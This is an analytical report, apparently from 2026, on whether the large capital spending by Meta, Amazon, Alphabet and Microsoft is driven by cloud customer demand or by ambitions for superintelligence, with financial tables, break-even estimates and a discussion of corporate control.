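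Zuckerberg describes the Muse agent as the product that realizes the vision of personal superintelligence. The agent can buy plane tickets, which is far short of superintelligence in the usual sense, so the phrase now covers both a distant research goal and something Meta already offers. Zuckerberg is still pursuing the research goal. On the October 2026 earnings call, he said he expected continued scaling to be enough to reach superintelligence and that a larger successor to Muse Wonder was in development, according to the Chinese transcript in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

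### How much Meta spends

Meta's capex has grown much faster than its revenue.

| Billions of dollars | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Capex | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Capital intensity | 38% | 51% | 54% |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

These capex figures include repayments on finance leases. *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that free cash flow was negative for the first time since 2012. Profit also fell in the third quarter, mostly because of a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen by 11%.

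Meta expects capex of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter, when Meta forecasts revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. If both forecasts hold, capex will be between 65% and 81% of revenue that quarter.

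Meta has freed up some of the cash by cutting elsewhere. Its workforce shrank by 15% in a year, and it has not bought back any shares for four quarters, after spending $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025. At the end of September it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. According to Rijo (2026), Meta's own forecasts imply that it will have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. In October it had no specific plan to sell shares.

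### The Louisiana and Texas ventures

Some of Meta's new data centres hardly appear in its capex, because other investors are paying for most of the construction. Meta owns 20% of two ventures, one in Louisiana with funds managed by Blue Owl and one in El Paso, Texas, with the investment firm BlackRock. Fitzgerald puts their combined expected cost at $41 billion. Meta has committed to invest its 20% share, about $8 billion, and will lease the finished sites, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

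Meta's capex would include all $41 billion if it built the sites alone, but the ventures keep the partners' $33 billion out of it. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's share will count as capex or only appear on the balance sheet as an investment. Once the sites open, Meta will record the cost as rent, as in the example of Alder.

The partners' share has a small effect on Meta's total. Spread over four years of construction, it is about $8 billion a year, or 6% of Meta's capex in 2026. The Louisiana budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers, which usually cost more than everything else in an AI data centre. Meta's capex will include the servers when it buys them.

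The partners take on less risk than ordinary landlords would. When Meta announced the Louisiana venture in October 2025, it said the initial lease would last only four years, with options to extend. But it also guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves early and the campus has lost too much value, Meta has to make a payment, up to a limit. Meta can therefore leave early, but it will probably have to pay to do so.

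### What advertising pays for

Meta's advertising revenue grew by 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Meta showed 10% more advertisements and charged an average of 14% more for each. It attributes part of this growth to AI that chooses which posts and advertisements people see. In the second quarter, for example, Meta reported that new advertising models had raised clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%.

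Suppose that Meta spends two thirds of its $140 billion on servers that last five and a half years, and the rest on buildings that last 25. Depreciation on that one year's spending would be about $19 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, Meta's advertising revenue is growing by about $52 billion a year. AI would have to produce more than a third of that growth to cover the depreciation alone, before electricity, staff or a return for investors. If Meta spends the same amount in 2027, AI would have to add another $19 billion a year.

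That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it because Meta does not publish an estimate of what its growth would have been without the new computing power. More people are also using its apps, a stronger economy has raised advertising prices, and Meta has been placing advertisements in more parts of its apps.

The gains from advertising are also weak evidence of whether Meta needs frontier models. Most systems that rank advertisements are specialised models trained on what people click and buy. Large language models, the kind of AI that Meta Superintelligence Labs builds, are starting to help, but in early pilots they raised one type of conversion on Instagram by only 1%. Zuckerberg expects much more from them, and says Meta is testing whether Muse Wonder can improve the recommendation and advertising systems on its own.

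### What Muse would have to earn

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. About a quarter of them use it on any given day. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average order is above $200. Most people will be able to use Muse for free. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse completes a sale. Meta also plans to sell subscriptions to heavy users and companies.

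Meta has not said how often Muse's users buy things or how large its fee will be. If a quarter of 10 million users each placed one $200 order a month and Meta kept 5%, Muse would handle $6 billion of sales a year and earn $300 million in fees, or $30 per user. With a billion users who behaved the same way, it would earn $30 billion a year, a large sum even for Meta. Earnings per user would probably fall as Muse grew, though, because people who rush to try a new shopping agent are likely to spend more than those who join later.

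Muse needs so much computing power that Meta has not launched it worldwide, according to *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares* (Riley, 2026). Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and highly profitable if efficiency keeps improving quickly for a few years after that. If computing power for each user cost $300 a year today and fees brought in $30, a tenfold improvement would only let Meta break even on computing. To make a large profit, it would need further savings or more revenue from each user. Zuckerberg notes that Meta already earns hundreds of dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and he expects Muse users to be worth more.

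### Whether the spending makes sense without superintelligence

In 2024, before the reorganisation, Meta's capex was 24% of its revenue. At the same share, Meta would spend about $60 billion in 2026, around $80 billion less than it is spending. Better advertising could justify some of the extra spending, and Muse might justify more, as might selling AI services and computing power to other companies. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, argued in July that Meta could use its planned capacity to serve valuable AI products even if its own models were not at the frontier.

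But a company that only wanted those products would not need to build all of this itself. It could license a frontier model from another developer, as Apple has done, and wait to see whether customers wanted an agent before building capacity for a billion of them. Meta already pays other developers for AI and cites this as one reason its expenses are rising. Zuckerberg says a substantial amount of Meta's computing power goes towards training models "to be a leading lab". That training is the hardest part of the budget to explain as a business-first investment.

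A business-first Meta would therefore probably spend well over $60 billion, but it would have little reason to build for the most optimistic forecasts of AI progress. Zuckerberg is building for those forecasts. In October 2025, he told analysts that Meta was "aggressively front-loading" capacity in case milestones came sooner than expected, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* (2025).

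### The cost of arriving late

Zuckerberg had explained the reasoning a month earlier on the podcast *Access*. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little was the greater risk. If superintelligence is possible in three years and a company has built on a five-year schedule, he argued, it will be unprepared for what he expects to be the most valuable technology in history. Meta's capex for 2025 and 2026 together will be about $210 billion, close to the amount he described.

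Suppose Meta can spend an extra $200 billion now. If superintelligence comes early, the money prevents a loss that Meta would suffer by arriving late. If it does not, Meta wastes all of the money, or half of it if the capacity can be used for something else. The table gives the smallest loss from arriving late that would make the extra spending worthwhile on average.

| Chance that the spending pays off | If Meta otherwise wastes $200 billion | If Meta otherwise wastes $100 billion |
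|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 trillion | $900 billion |
| 25% | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| 50% | $200 billion | $100 billion |

To accept the argument, someone who puts the chance at 10% and expects no other use for the data centres would have to believe that arriving late would cost Meta about as much as the whole company was worth in October 2026, close to $1.8 trillion. At 50%, the argument works even if arriving late would cost only $200 billion.

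The chance in the table is smaller than the chance that superintelligence comes early, because the extra chips must also help Meta build it in time. Having plenty of chips did not put Meta among the leaders when it released Llama 4. If superintelligence has a 25% chance of coming early, and the extra spending has a one-in-three chance of putting Meta among the leaders, the overall chance is about 8%. For the spending to break even, being late would then have to cost Meta $2.2 trillion. A loss that large is still possible, since superintelligence could make its owners worth far more than Meta is today.

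Servers last about five and a half years, and newer chips overtake them well before that. If Meta buys chips for a breakthrough it expects in 2029, and the breakthrough comes in 2033, it will have to buy chips again. Buildings and power connections keep their value for longer, so building them too early costs less. Meta seems to have planned for this. Li says that Meta is trying to maximise its capacity for 2026 and 2027, but that for 2028 onwards it is preparing sites and networks and will decide on servers later.

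The weakest assumption is that a late company stays behind, and Meta's record is evidence against it. Llama 4 left the company well behind its rivals in April 2025, but 18 months later Meta had a model that it describes as being at the frontier. Catching up was expensive but possible. If superintelligence works like earlier AI, a company that arrives two years late will lose some customers and profits, then sell a similar product.

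Zuckerberg's best reply would be that superintelligence may not work like earlier AI. A system that improves itself could extend its lead faster than competitors could catch up. In his 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly. Anyone who expects that improvement to accelerate has a good reason to spend almost anything to avoid being late, unless they also expect several companies to reach superintelligence within a year or two of each other.

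Zuckerberg also thinks that Meta would waste much less than the full amount. He told analysts in October 2025 that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power in its core business, and in the worst case would stop building until it needed the capacity it already had. In 2026 it could also have sold the capacity at a profit. But it might not be able to do so if AI progress disappointed everyone, because other developers would have spare chips at the same time and the price would fall.

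Even so, Meta could lose $200 billion, about 11% of its market value, and still have a very profitable advertising business, so it can reasonably take a risk that Amodei would have to avoid.

### How Zuckerberg can hold this course

Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but controls 60.6% of the votes, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Nearly all his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while most shareholders have Class A shares, which carry one. He can therefore choose the whole board by himself. If Meta wasted $200 billion, his share of the loss would be about $27 billion, and shareholders who could not outvote him would bear the rest.

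Zuckerberg has used this power before. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost more than $80 billion between 2020 and 2025. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital, a shareholder, asked Meta to limit its spending on the division to $5 billion a year. Meta's shares lost nearly two thirds of their value that year. Zuckerberg cut jobs, but the division's loss grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. He first promised to reduce the loss in 2026, when he wanted the money for AI. It was to fall from as much as $19 billion that year to about $15 billion in 2027.

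Zuckerberg has funded Reality Labs for years against shareholders' wishes, which makes his commitment to superintelligence more credible, though the division's results are less reassuring about his judgement. Its smart glasses are selling well and will soon include Muse, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $443 million. Meta's capex in that quarter was nearly twice the division's largest annual loss.

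AI spending also started to threaten Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. His share of the votes falls when Meta issues new Class A shares to pay employees or raise money. Share buybacks used to make up for this, and helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%, but Meta now wants the cash for data centres.

In October 2026, Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares, Class C. In January 2027, shareholders are due to receive one for each share they own. Meta can then issue as many more as it likes without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. It can use them to raise money, buy companies or, as Hoffman (2026) notes in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, recruit AI stars. Zuckerberg can also sell a fifth of his own Class C shares immediately, which would reduce his stake by about a tenth without reducing his votes. To sell the rest, he must give up an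 equal number of voting shares.

AI was one reason for the plan, but Zuckerberg also wanted to be able to pay a proposed California wealth tax and keep his charitable pledges without losing control of Meta. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that he first asked for 20 Class C shares for each existing share, which a committee of directors called "excessive". The suing shareholders allege that he threatened to block Meta from selling any new voting shares to fund its plans. If so, he was willing to put his control ahead of at least one way of paying for superintelligence.

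Facebook dropped a similar plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. This time the Delaware Court of Chancery has scheduled a trial for April (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide*). Even if the shareholders win, Zuckerberg will keep the votes he has now. Meta estimated in a filing that it could raise about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his majority, enough to pay for five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

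## Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon: the cloud companies with the largest budgets

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each spent more than Meta in the third quarter of 2026, and their executives justify almost all of this spending by pointing to customers. All three run large cloud businesses. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the biggest, followed by Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

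### How a cloud company pays for a data centre

A cloud company builds data centres, fills them with chips and rents most of the chips out, by the hour or under contracts lasting several years. It uses the rest for its own products and research. Many chips can do either job, so the company can train a model on capacity that customers aren't currently renting. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls capacity that can switch between uses "fungible", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

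Signed orders make it safer to build early because they move the risk of an empty building to the customer. Suppose a cloud company spends $50 billion on a data centre, including $35 billion for chips that will be out of date in about five years, and pays $2 billion a year to run it. If a customer signs a five-year contract for the whole site at $13 billion a year, the company collects $65 billion, spends $10 billion on running costs and ends up $5 billion ahead, with a building it can use for decades. If it builds without a contract and rents out only 60% of the site at the same price, it is $21 billion short after five years.

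Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon each have a backlog of more than half a trillion dollars in orders they have signed but not yet delivered.

| Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 201.9 | 127.6 | 92.3 |
| Cloud revenue (growth in a year) | 46.0 (39%) | 30.7 (103%) | 33.2 (48%) |
| Capex | 78.7 | 51.4 | 45.2 |
| Capital intensity | 39% | 40% | 49% |
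| Backlog | 578 | 568 | 677 |
| Capex forecast for all of 2026 | about 220 | 195–205 | about 170 |

Amazon's and Microsoft's capex figures include new finance leases but Alphabet's does not, which makes Alphabet's spending look slightly smaller by comparison. Microsoft's backlog also includes subscriptions to office software, which need far less computing power than AI does.

The value of Microsoft's backlog depends on the customers behind it, and in January 2026 the company disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the total. The backlog stood at $392 billion in September 2025, when an analyst asked how much of it depended on a few customers. The chief financial officer, Amy Hood, replied that it covered "customers of all sizes", as CRN Asia reports. That figure did not yet include OpenAI's new order for $250 billion of Azure services. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports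 that the backlog was $677 billion a year later. OpenAI's order was almost as large as the entire increase of $285 billion.

AWS has a similar problem. Its backlog was $200 billion in the autumn of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. It has nearly tripled since. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with AWS, and OpenAI has added about $100 billion to its original $38 billion contract. These commitments equal roughly 40% of the present backlog, although the two start-ups have already used part of what they ordered. If one of them failed, AWS could rent the chips to someone else, but probably at a lower price.

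### Amazon's capex, with and without the warehouses

Amazon spent $128 billion on capex in 2025 and expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In February, it had planned to spend $200 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised that figure in July because memory had become more expensive (Fortune, 2026). The extra $20 billion mostly pays for higher prices, so it is poor evidence of growing ambition.

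Amazon's total also includes warehouses, delivery robots and satellites. Fitzgerald reports AWS's capex separately, and Amazon (2026) publishes revenue and profit for each part of the company.

| Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | AWS | Rest of Amazon | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46.0 | 155.9 | 201.9 |
| Operating profit | 17.8 | 10.3 | 28.1 |
| Capex | 51.1 | 27.6 | 78.7 |
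| Capital intensity | 111% | 18% | 39% |

AWS spent more on capex than it earned in revenue. Amazon as a whole looks less capital-intensive than Meta, whose capex was 54% of revenue, because Amazon's total includes revenue from its shops and advertising. AWS's share of Amazon's capex is approximately 65% on these figures, but Fitzgerald puts it at over 73%, which would make AWS's capital intensity higher still. Some of AWS's capex is not for AI, because customers still rent ordinary computers and storage.

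Jassy justifies the budget by pointing to demand. He told investors in October that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. In July he had said that Amazon would not be able to meet all the demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald reports that when an analyst asked about the cost, Jassy acknowledged that it might be more convenient if the opportunity arrived over 25 years, but said, "We can fund this plan."

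AWS's revenue is $184 billion a year. To reach $1 trillion, it would have to grow by 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. The slower path is plausible, since AWS is growing by 39% a year. The faster path would require it to sustain roughly that rate for five years, though it was growing by only 20% as recently as the autumn of 2025.

The results so far are good enough to support more building. AWS's quarterly operating profit was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $26 billion at an annual rate. Over those 12 months, Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. If two thirds to three quarters of that was for AWS, each dollar it invested came with 16 to 18 cents of extra annual profit, after depreciation. This measure is crude because some of the new data centres haven't opened yet, which makes the return look too low, and older ones produced part of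 the extra profit, which makes it look too high. Still, a company with no interest in superintelligence could accept a return like that.

Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in cash over the 12 months, $42.4 billion less than it spent on property and equipment, so it has to find the difference elsewhere. Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If demand weakened, Amazon could stop ordering chips fairly quickly and let its cash flow recover. OpenAI could not do the same, because its operations lose money even before capital spending.

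### Amazon's AGI group and its stake in Anthropic

Amazon has had a group with AGI in its name since 2023, when Rohit Prasad, then head scientist for the Alexa voice assistant, took charge of building its largest models. The group's Nova models, which Amazon announced in December 2024, competed mainly on price and speed. The same month, Amazon opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco to work on agents. A year later, Jassy announced that Prasad was leaving and put the AGI group, the chip designers and the quantum computing researchers under Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive.

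The group's name is more ambitious than its known work. Its models go into Alexa and the catalogue AWS offers customers, and Jassy does not rely on them to justify spending $220 billion. When Amazon announced its 2026 budget in February, Jassy listed AI as one opportunity alongside chips, robotics and satellites.

Amazon's stronger connection to AGI is its minority stake in Anthropic. Amazon agreed to invest $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, then another $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium, and AWS built Project Rainier, a cluster of data centres, for Anthropic. AWS also sells access to Claude, so if Claude does well, Amazon earns money from renting out the chips and reselling the model, and its stake in Anthropic rises in value.

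Gains on the shares can exceed profits from the cloud. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from investments (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026, *Amazon postQ*). The main cause was probably Anthropic's new share price after it raised money in May. The income was three times AWS's operating profit in the third quarter, but Amazon cannot spend the gain on chips unless it sells the shares.

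In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Amazon sells access to both companies' models through its Bedrock service, along with models from SpaceX and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. According to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist in two or three years, and most companies to use several at once.

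That forecast is better evidence of Amazon's strategy than the name of its research group. Zuckerberg justifies Meta's spending by citing the danger of reaching superintelligence late. If Jassy is right, being late is not very dangerous, because customers will have half a dozen good models to choose from and will need somewhere to run them. Amazon can then profit almost regardless of which developer wins. It would do badly if one developer pulled far ahead and built its own data centres, though its shares in two of the leading developers give it some protection.

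### Google DeepMind's original goal

DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI long before it was a common ambition. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 and described their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. DeepMind had no significant products when Google bought it in 2014.

For years Google paid for research that few customers would see, such as programs that played Go and video games. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A business-first company might have funded some of this work, since DeepMind also worked on saving electricity in Google's data centres, but it would have been less likely to keep paying for such large losses for so long. If ambition is measured by what a company gives up, this spending is some of the best evidence that any of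 the three companies has had a transformative goal, though the sums were tiny compared with Alphabet's present budget.

DeepMind's goal sometimes conflicted with Google's business. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended those talks in 2021. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, and made the combined laboratory responsible for the Gemini models in Google's products.

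The laboratory's researchers still write about the path from AGI to superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues did in 2026, and its models now answer questions in Google Search. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described to investors the benefits of AI for Search, YouTube and Cloud (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). An outsider cannot split Alphabet's budget between AGI research and products, because a better Gemini model serves both.

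### What Alphabet's capex and cash flow show

Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure was for servers and network equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest was for data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Most of the effect on profits will come later, through depreciation. If the buildings last 20 years on average, this quarter's spending will add about $1.6 billion to depreciation in each later quarter. Total depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, so another year of building at this rate would raise the quarterly figure by about 75%.

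Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, but this figure overstates how much the company is overspending. Its operations produced $42.3 billion of cash, 13% less than a year earlier, although operating profit rose 30%. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, traces the difference mainly to cash tied up in items such as unpaid bills and inventory. Alphabet put $3.2 billion into inventory, largely to prepare for sales of its AI chips. It also paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been slightly below zero.

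Alphabet had $24.5 billion left over in the same quarter of 2025, so a result even slightly below zero is a large change. The company has stopped buying back shares and started selling them. It announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt. Alphabet expects capex to rise significantly in 2027, and Gerut puts the figure at $300 billion.

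Investors worry most that Google Search will be too weak to help pay for Alphabet's AI investment. Search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. This threat to Search gives Alphabet a defensive reason to spend that neither Amazon nor Microsoft has to the same degree. If AI is going to replace the search page, Google wants the replacement to be Gemini, and it would need competitive models for that even if nobody ever built AGI.

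### What Alphabet has promised to buy

Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The contracts cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights for YouTube. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started, and given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, like the one at Lake Mariner that helps Anthropic.

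Alphabet's purchase commitments are slightly larger than Anthropic's, but they equal less than two years of Alphabet's revenue, compared with 13 years of revenue for Anthropic. The two totals overlap because Anthropic has promised to buy computing power from Google, and Google has to buy the parts to supply it.

Signed customer orders account for only some of Alphabet's purchase commitments. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36% in the third quarter, so it spends about 64 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving the whole $568 billion backlog would cost about $360 billion, including staff, electricity and equipment that Google already owns. The purchase commitments exceed that cost by more than $560 billion. Even if Google earned no profit on the backlog, they would exceed the cost by about $356 billion.

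Alphabet must therefore be buying for customers who have not signed yet, for its own products or for research. Google Cloud's revenue has just doubled in a year, so Alphabet has good reason to expect many more customers. Search and YouTube also reach billions of people and need a lot of computing power to run Gemini. Any spending that these don't explain could be for a large AGI programme, but it does not show that there is one.

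### Google's chips as a product

Google has designed TPUs for more than a decade. At first it used them only for its own services, and later it began renting them to cloud customers. Now it also sells them as complete systems with software and networking, as Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, explains in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

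TPUs let Google avoid paying some of Nvidia's profit margin, which is valuable whatever Google uses them for. Google's decision to supply them to Anthropic, whose models compete directly with Gemini, is more informative about its ambitions. Like SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, it suggests that Google either doesn't see itself in a close race to AGI or has chips to spare. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so, like Amazon, it would share in Anthropic's success.

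### Why Microsoft's forecast fell

In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. The reason was late delivery by some of the companies it leases capacity from, not lower demand. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Hood as saying "we still have demand that exceeds supply". The late capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027 and raise Microsoft's spending then.

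The delay also explains why Microsoft's capex in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, after it had forecast more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. About three quarters of that was spent on short-lived assets, mostly processors and memory. Microsoft can slow that kind of spending within months if Azure's customers want less, whereas a half-built data centre is hard to abandon. This pattern is consistent with Microsoft buying chips once it knows it can rent them out.

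### Nadella's test for AGI

In February 2025 Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real test was economic growth, and that if AI was as important as the Industrial Revolution, the world economy should grow by about 10% a year.

The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 10% it would double in about seven. This makes Nadella's test harder to pass than most definitions of AGI. It is also much harder to game, because a model that does very well in exams but changes little at work would fail. The test suits Microsoft, which earns money when businesses find AI useful enough to pay for. Nadella was still linking AI to economic value in October 2026, when he told investors that customers' spending on agents was "tied directly to the value these agents deliver",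 according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

Growth of 10% would be a late sign of AGI, however, because companies could take years to make good use of a machine as capable as their staff, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. A developer that waited for such growth before concluding that AGI was near would find out long after its competitors. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI shows that it has not waited.

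### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025, when the two companies rewrote their agreement. Their new terms gave Microsoft a share in AGI if OpenAI built it, and the freedom to build AGI without OpenAI:

- Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion at the time.
- It could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI made after reaching AGI.
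- It kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, if that came sooner.
- It could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so.
- OpenAI placed its $250 billion order with Azure, but no longer had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing power.

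The companies revised the agreement in April 2026 so that a declaration of AGI would no longer affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Those payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but is no longer the only cloud company that can sell OpenAI's models, and by October Amazon was offering GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. Microsoft gave up some exclusivity for more secure income, which is a sensible trade whether it doubts declarations of AGI or thinks AGI might come before 2030.

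### The "humanist superintelligence" team

In November 2025, nine days after announcing the agreement that gave it new freedom, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business. He called the goal "humanist superintelligence", promised systems for particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. In March 2026 Microsoft put another executive in charge of the Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could concentrate on models.

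In September 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct for the team's MAI models. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that the models must not resist or evade human control, must always give priority to human intentions and must not set their own goals. These limits appeal to a bank that is nervous about autonomous software, but a careful developer of superintelligence might want them too, so the code does little to show whether Microsoft mainly has such customers or superintelligence in mind.

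Microsoft's use of scarce chips is better evidence. In October 2025, when demand for Azure already exceeded capacity, Nadella said that Microsoft was turning some business away. "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability", he said, because that would set Microsoft apart in the long run. His reason was commercial, although the choice itself suggests a transformative goal. Microsoft did not want to depend on OpenAI's models forever or to be left with only computing capacity to rent out.

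### How well Microsoft's hedge works

Microsoft appears to be hedging between a transformative strategy and a business-first one. If AI improves gradually and businesses adopt it at their own pace, Microsoft earns money from Azure and Copilot. If OpenAI builds AGI soon, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and can use its models. If OpenAI falls behind, Microsoft has its own researchers and sells access to Anthropic's models.

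This hedge costs Microsoft little in most scenarios because the same data centres serve every part of it. But if OpenAI runs out of money, Microsoft would lose value on its stake and a large part of its backlog at the same time, and Azure would be left with capacity built for OpenAI. Microsoft's own superintelligence team could use some of the spare chips, but would not pay rent for them. A sudden success at another company would also be a problem for Microsoft, particularly if that company kept its best models to itself.

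### Counting "superintelligence" on earnings calls

Fitzgerald counts how often executives say "superintelligence" on quarterly earnings calls. The count was zero for both Amazon and Google on their October 2026 calls. Zuckerberg discussed superintelligence on Meta's call the same week.

The count shows how executives want investors to judge their spending. Jassy and Pichai were asking shareholders to accept negative free cash flow, and they defended it by citing orders, growth rates and margins, which investors can check next quarter. They may have avoided mentioning superintelligence because they aren't pursuing it, or because talking about it would have frightened investors already nervous about the cost. Investors can also sue executives over misleading forecasts, which discourages speculation about technology that doesn't exist yet.

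Suppose that an executive at a company pursuing AGI would avoid the term on 60% of such calls, and one at a business-first company on 95%. Hearing a call without it should then move someone from 50% to only about 61% in favour of business-first, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks.

For Alphabet, the count matters less than what is already known about Google DeepMind, whose researchers discuss superintelligence in papers published under the company's name. For Amazon, the count fits Jassy's forecasts and the range of models on Bedrock, which were already consistent with each other, so it adds a little evidence. The count also depends on the word chosen, since an executive can talk about AGI, frontier models or AI that does the work of a scientist and still score zero.

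### Following demand or joining a race

The cloud companies may be spending this much to meet customers' orders, or to compete in a race to AGI that they prefer not to mention to investors. In November 2025 Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum, told Fortune (2025) that cloud companies were spending "because they know they have to". He pointed out that capacity for 2026 was sold out, but his remark could equally describe companies that are afraid of falling behind.

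The evidence for demand is strong. Customers take new capacity as soon as it opens, and Microsoft spent less than planned only because suppliers were late. Profits are rising with spending. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit rose from about $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, or by $30 billion at an annual rate, while Alphabet's total capex over the 12 months was about $160 billion. Annualised cloud profit therefore rose by 19 cents for each dollar of capex, even though much of that capex served Search and research. Sales of TPU systems, which need little capex, account for part of the increase, so the true return on data centres is lower.

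Competition still affects how much each company builds. *Google is not losing the AI race* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July Pichai admitted that Google's models needed to get better at coding but denied that the company was losing. He was describing a contest for customers, which a company can be desperate to win without expecting superintelligence. Alphabet has made commitments beyond its backlog and Microsoft has turned away paying customers, which both suggest that executives are buying more than present orders require. Neither company has said how much of its computing power goes to its own frontier research, which would be the most helpful figure.

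The two explanations also overlap, because some of the largest customers are in the race themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic order far more computing power than their present sales justify, partly because they expect AGI. A cloud company that fills their orders therefore spends as though it expected AGI too. Jassy can truthfully tell investors, as CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports, that he builds "because we see the demand", even though much of that demand depends on other people's belief in AGI.

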